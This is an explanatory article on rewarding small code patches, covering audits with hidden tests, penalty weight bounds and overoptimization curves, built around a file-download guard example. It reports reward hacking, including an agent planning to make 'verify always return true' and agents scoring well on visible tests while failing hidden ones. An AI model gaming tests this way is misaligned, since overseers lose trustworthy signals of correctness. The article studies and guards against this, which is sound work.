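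Omissions look more common in *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of 100 accepted patches that failed the stronger tests, 47 contained logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed edge conditions. Guards often handle edge conditions, but the paper's count doesn't separate out missing guards. For 53 of the tasks, the new tests at first required details of the developers' patch that other valid fixes need not share, and the researchers had to correct them, so a failed generated test is a reason to investigate a patch but not enough to reject it.

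### When somebody has to decide what was intended

Sometimes two versions behave differently and nothing in the project shows which is right. The researchers inspected 77 patches on SWE-bench Verified and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, even after consulting the issue, the tests and the developers' fix. The developers' fix doesn't always show which behaviour is right, because it can change some behaviour by accident.

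The download function has the same problem once the base folder contains the link to the company's archive. Comparing the four-line patch with the eight-line draft now turns up two differences:

| Request | Four-line patch | Eight-line draft |
|---|---|---|
| `/etc/passwd` | 200, sends the file | 403, refuses |
| `archive/2019.pdf` | 200, sends the file | 403, refuses |

The draft refuses both files, and both are outside the base folder. It is right to refuse the password file, but whether it should refuse the archived one depends on why somebody created the link, which further testing can't show. The refusal is a bug if customers are supposed to have access to old reports, but it protects the archive if an employee made the link for internal use.

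The best way to find out is to ask the person responsible for the files about the actual request. "Should a customer be able to download `archive/2019.pdf`?" is easier to answer than "Is this patch correct?" Becker and colleagues similarly sent engineers at Meta a short message asking whether a particular change in behaviour was intended. The engineers reported that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes.

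If nobody knows, it is usually safer to keep the refusal for now. A customer who can't open an old report will probably complain, and the company can then correct the rule, but someone who can download the password file has no reason to tell the company. The balance is different when a refusal does immediate harm, for example if a doctor needs medical records in an emergency.

The answer should go into the test suite so that the next person doesn't have to ask again. Suppose the company wants customers to have the archive. One new test checks that a request for `/etc/passwd` returns 403, and another checks that a request for `archive/2019.pdf` returns 200. The four-line patch fails the password test and the eight-line draft fails the archive test, so the fix has to keep part B and also permit the archive.

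## How to set and audit a size objective

The checks on a single patch can take minutes to days, so nobody can run every check on every patch from a repair tool, a training run or a large team. Whoever sets the size objective has to decide in advance how size affects the score, then measure whether patches are losing needed lines as a result.

### Ranking correctness above size

Ranking patches by correctness first and using size only to break ties stops saved lines from making up for a failed test, but it doesn't protect lines that no test covers. An automatic system can only judge correctness by whether a patch passes the tests, so all the passing patches tie and the smallest is chosen. In the file-download example, six patches pass, and the rule selects {A, C}, the four-line patch that sends `/etc/passwd` to anyone who requests it. The rule works like a size penalty with a tiny weight,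 which still favours removing an untested line however small the weight is.

*Beyond Passing Tests* reports that 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that accept an incorrect patch. It also describes an agent that planned, during training, to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true", which would be a very short patch. The review concludes that a correctness term in a reward does not prevent degenerate code.

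Putting correctness first is still worthwhile, because it stops a system from accepting known failures to save lines.

### Six ways to handle size

The table compares six designs on two patches for the download function. {A, C} is the unsafe patch, and {B, C, D} is the smallest correct one. All scores use the original three tests.

| Design | {A, C}, 4 lines | {B, C, D}, 6 lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
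| No size term | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Instruction only | no size score | no size score | depends on the model |
| Cap of 8 lines | accepted | accepted | tie |
| Penalty of 0.02 per line if the patch passes | 0.92 | 0.88 | unsafe patch wins |
| Credit for needed lines | 1.00 | 0.97 | unsafe patch wins |
| Shrinking afterwards, same tests | unchanged | loses the log line | neither is correct |

An objective with no size term doesn't reward dropping a guard. The downside is over-editing, which can get worse when a model trains on test results alone. Anyone who wants a size term still needs results without one as a baseline to judge the term's effect.

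An instruction to keep changes small is easy to add or withdraw, and it can include exceptions, as Ponytail's rules do for validation and security. Its effect varies between models, though. Asking for minimal changes helped Gemini 2.0 Flash repair Verilog but made GPT-4 worse at it, so the instruction needs to be tested again whenever the model changes.

A cap on patch size gives no reward for going below the limit, so adding a guard isn't penalised if the patch stays within it. But a cap set too low does harm. A limit of five lines, for example, would accept {A, C} and reject {B, C, D}. The limit should therefore be well above the size of most past fixes, and a person should review any patch that exceeds it, rather than having it fail automatically.

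A size penalty should apply only to passing patches. If every attempt at a bug fails, an unconditional penalty ranks the attempts by size alone, so a patch that changes nothing ranks first. In one of Zhan and colleagues' training runs, 14% of the groups of attempts had no passing patch. Ke and colleagues also withhold the penalty until enough attempts at a bug pass, and their version needs no reference patch. Removing this threshold lowered their model's pass rate on Python bugs from 91.2% to 90.7%, less than one bug in 164. With a lower threshold and a maximum penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.05, the rate was 85.1%. The strength of the penalty therefore seems to matter more than when it starts, although Ke and colleagues say the best settings vary with the difficulty of the bugs.

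*PreciseCoder* gives credit for needed lines, which requires a reference patch for every training task and adds 5% to 7% to training time. Where no reference exists, Zhan and colleagues suggest using a model's own fix that passes the tests, but that fix may itself lack the guard. For code with many untested guards, their variant that rewards passing tests and repairing faults but ignores extra lines looks safer. It would give both download patches the same score, and it still shortened edits in their one comparison.

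Unlike other designs that favour small patches, shrinking a finished patch keeps the longer version, so a tool can compare the two. A model trained with a size penalty, for example, may never write the longer version. The comparison has to include tests that the shrinking step didn't use, such as the project's whole suite and a set of attacks. If the two versions behave differently and nobody can explain why, the longer one should stay.

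Adding any second term to a reward can worsen performance on the first. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, added running time to a reward for correct programs. They found that small problems, such as noisy timing, could make more programs fail while barely speeding them up. They kept correctness steady only after redesigning the tests, the reward and the training method. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a model was trained to write in each user's personal style, and its style score rose from 46.3 to 66.2, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 30.5% to 26.2%.

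### Setting the weight

A fixed penalty of λ per line should stay below roughly q/k, where q is the chance that a test catches the removal of a k-line guard. Above that limit, by the earlier rule, removing the guard increases the expected reward. To estimate q, an operator can delete 100 known guards, one at a time, from programs like those in the training data. If a test fails after 12 of the deletions, the estimate is 12%, and the penalty should stay below 0.12/3 = 0.04 per line to protect a three-line guard. This limit works only on average, because a model may learn to recognise the kinds of guard that tests never cover.

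The operator can then try a reward on saved patches, which takes far less compute than a training run. Zhan and colleagues scored the same saved attempts under three rewards and counted the groups in which every attempt received the same score, because the model learns nothing from those groups. They made up 65% of groups with tests alone, 48% with Ke and colleagues' size penalty and 39% with Zhan and colleagues' own reward. Chambon and colleagues also use an offline simulator to choose promising reward settings.

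To check whether a reward encourages removing guards, an auditor can take 50 saved patches that contain a guard, make a copy of each without it, and score both versions. If the copies usually score higher, training will favour dropping guards.

### When a passing patch always outranks a failing one

The weight must also be small enough that a small patch that fails never scores higher than a larger one that passes. Zhan and colleagues prove a limit on this weight for their reward, which gives weight 1 − λ to passing and λ to F₁, their score for needed lines and repaired faults. λ is a share of the reward, not a penalty per line.

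Suppose the model makes G attempts at a bug and a share p of them pass. Training standardises each term across the G attempts by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

1. The pass term is 1 or 0, with mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). After standardising, a passing patch has √((1 − p)/p) and a failing one has −√(p/(1 − p)). The gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)). It is smallest when half the attempts pass, and then it equals 2.
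2. The squares of G standardised values add up to G. For any two of them, a and b, a² + b² is therefore at most G. Since (a − b)² is never more than 2(a² + b²), the gap between a and b is at most √(2G).
3. In the worst case, a passing patch leads by 2 on the pass term and trails by √(2G) on F₁. It still ranks higher if 2(1 − λ) > λ√(2G).

Solving for λ gives:

- λ < 2 / (2 + √(2G))

For groups of six, the limit on λ is 2/(2 + 3.46) = 0.37, and Zhan and colleagues use 1/3. If three of the six attempts pass and the worst case occurs, the passing patch scores 0.667 − 0.577 = 0.09 at λ = 1/3, and the failing one −0.09. At λ = 0.4, the passing patch scores −0.09 and the failing one 0.09, so training would favour the failing patch.

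The limit falls as groups grow:

| Attempts per bug (G) | Limit on λ |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.20 |

With eight attempts per group, the limit is 1/3, so anyone who copies Zhan and colleagues' weight but uses larger groups loses the guarantee. The proof doesn't depend on how F₁ works, so the limit also applies to a size score, as long as training standardises the two terms separately. If training adds the terms first and standardises the total, any λ up to 1/2 preserves the guarantee, because F₁ lies between 0 and 1.

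Exceeding the limit need not cause much harm, because the worst case is rare. When Zhan and colleagues raised the weight λ from 0 to 1/6 on their smallest model, the share of edited lines that were needed rose from 33.4% to 63.6%, and the pass rate fell by 2.9 points. Between 1/6 and 5/6, which is far above the limit, neither figure changed by more than 2.5 points.

The limit does not protect a guard that no test covers. Patches with and without the guard have the same pass term, so the second term determines which patch scores better, whatever the value of λ.

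### Audit tasks with a needed line

To find out whether an objective removes untested lines, an auditor needs tasks in which somebody knows that a line is needed but the visible tests pass without it. They can be made like this:

1. Choose a program with a line that matters, and write a hidden test that fails without the line.
2. Remove any visible test that also fails without it.
3. Add a different bug, with a visible test that fails because of it.
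4. Make sure that the task description or the existing code shows that the line is needed.
5. Write a reference patch and confirm that it passes both the visible and the hidden tests.

Step 4 keeps the task fair, since nobody can be expected to keep a rule they had no way of knowing. The examples of lost lines from earlier make suitable tasks:

| Kind of loss | Visible test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
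| Guard left out of the fix | refuse `../secret` | refuse `/etc/passwd` |
| Existing guard deleted | withdraw 100 from 100 | refuse to withdraw −50 |
| Check disabled | allow a legitimate transfer | stop a fraudulent one |
| One caller fixed | refuse `../secret` on the web page | refuse it in the mobile app |

The auditor runs each task with and without the size objective, then compares the share of patches that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones.

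*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) separates visible from hidden tests on a much larger scale, although without a size objective. It gives coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passes both sets.

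Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap was also larger for bigger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap, a measure of the bad cases, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

Zhao and colleagues probably go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without doing what the developer wanted. Weaker models had larger gaps, and they may have been unable to make the features work together. Running each audit task with and without the size objective avoids this problem, because lack of skill should affect both runs, and only the difference between them is attributed to the objective.

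The hidden tests must stay out of training and prompt tuning, or they become another target to optimise for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an evaluation sample can stop representing current work as projects, models and permissions change, so an auditor should add new tasks regularly.

### Plotting size against held-out success

An auditor needs results at several levels of pressure to make patches smaller, because a result from one setting doesn't show where a size objective starts to do harm. The auditor could vary, for example, the weight of the size penalty, the length of training, or the number of passing patches from which a tool keeps the smallest.

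The last of these is easy to calculate. Suppose that 5% of a model's passing patches lack a needed guard, and that these are always shorter than the rest. If a tool generates n passing patches and keeps the smallest, the chance that the guard is missing is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Passing patches to choose from | Chance that the smallest lacks the guard |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

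The visible tests pass every time and the average patch gets smaller, so an ordinary report would show steady improvement. The model is no worse than before, but choosing patches by size has made a rare mistake the usual result.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured curves of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then had a language model write n answers and kept the one that a small scorer liked best. As n grew, the small scorer's rating kept rising, while the large scorer's rating rose, peaked and fell. This formula fits the large scorer's rating:

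- R = d(α − βd)

In the formula, d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

They also tried a common training remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model. In their setup it worked like stopping early and didn't give a better result for the same amount of movement, although they suspect this depends on the training settings.

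A newer study adds the amount of data behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

- √min(log M, K)

M is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the scorer, and K is the limit on how far the model may move. Once K passes log M, more optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

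Both studies concern learned scores rather than test suites, so their formulas don't carry over directly. Still, Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that adding more data of the same kind permits only a little more optimisation pressure. For the download function, a single request for `/etc/passwd` would rule out {A, C}, which a thousand more requests for ordinary files would not do.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes cases in which the true result improves throughout, drops from the start, or drops and then recovers, instead of rising and then falling. The shape of the curve depends on how the errors in the score relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. For the download function, any size penalty favours {A, C}, so the decline starts immediately.

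An auditor should therefore plot success on ordinary bugs separately from success on the tasks with a planted line. Size pressure may improve the ordinary results by reducing clumsy rewrites, while also removing more guards. A combined average could hide the missing guards, especially if the planted tasks are a small part of the set.

The pressure to reduce patch size should stay at the last setting where the planted lines survive as often as they do without a size objective. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends treating it as an incident when a score rises while its link to real quality weakens, even if quality is still above the minimum. For patches, the warning sign is that average size keeps falling while a growing share of passing patches fail the hidden tests.

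More rounds of revision don't reliably solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues tracked their agents over many rounds, and the gap never closed. In several settings the worst cases became worse. With OpenAI's Codex, the largest gap came from a search that kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests.

### Damage to correct programs

The audit should also include the damage rate on correct programs. The usual calculation relies on the ordinary tests, so it misses cases where a model deletes an untested guard. The correct programs should therefore have hidden tests for their guards too.

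A low damage rate can also mean that a model rarely changes anything, so it should be reported with the share of real bugs repaired. If the training data includes correct programs, the rate no longer shows how the model behaves in an unfamiliar situation. Zhan and colleagues mark such results with an asterisk.

It helps to sort the damage by cause. Zhan and colleagues' smallest PreciseCoder model had an average damage rate of 13.5%. In the run whose reasoning they analysed, it returned an empty answer for 6.7% of the correct programs because it had reached its output limit. An empty answer presumably fails the tests, so perhaps half of the damage came from reaching this limit rather than from bad edits, and changing the size penalty wouldn't fix that.

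### How many runs are enough

A clean result from a small audit is easy to overrate. If a model drops a guard in a share r of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

- r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 runs, r is 9.5%, so Ponytail's 30 clean security runs can't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten. The quick approximation 3/n gives 10%.

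The same formula shows how many runs it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

| True failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task are not independent. A model that avoids the danger in a task once will probably avoid it again. Suppose 30 runs consist of five attempts at each of six tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, leaving the equivalent of about 10 independent runs. The highest failure rate compatible with the results is then about 26%. Running 30 different tasks once each would give much better evidence than running six tasks five times each.

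Comparing two objectives takes more runs than finding a single failure. An auditor needs about 430 independent runs for each objective to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lost guards from 5% to 10% at the 5% significance level. If the auditor has tried ten weights and picked the best, part of its lead is probably luck, so the auditor should repeat the audit of that weight on new tasks.

### Size as a team metric

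In a team, people can respond to a size metric by changing what they write, how they divide their work or what they leave out. A total is the worst choice, because anyone can lower it by doing less. A target for net lines is almost as bad, since it rewards every deletion. The median number of changed lines per patch is safer, and more useful when these figures appear beside it:

- how long reviewers take
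- how many checks the patches removed, and how many of those removals have a written reason
- the share of patches that add or change a test
- the bugs and reversals that people later trace to each patch

Tests should not count towards size. Suppose a programmer fixes the bank's withdrawal function in two lines, adds the missing three-line guard and writes a four-line test for the guard. Counting all nine lines discourages both the guard and the test that would stop somebody from deleting it later. Comments that explain a check should also be exempt, since one in OpenSSH's `sigdie` might have prevented the removal of its guard.

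A guard should be exempt from the size objective if its author can name an input it must refuse and supplies a test that fails without the guard. Exempting everything that looks like a check would be too generous, because the 60 lines GPT-5.4 added to a one-line fix included plenty of validation. A reviewer still has to judge whether the input could really occur, since a model can easily write tests for pointless code.

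A small patch needs as careful a review as a large one. Zhan and colleagues recommend that people review their models' patches, because precise, minimal edits may make subtle mistakes harder to spot. A team can use a size limit to decide when to split a patch, but a patch under the limit still needs review.
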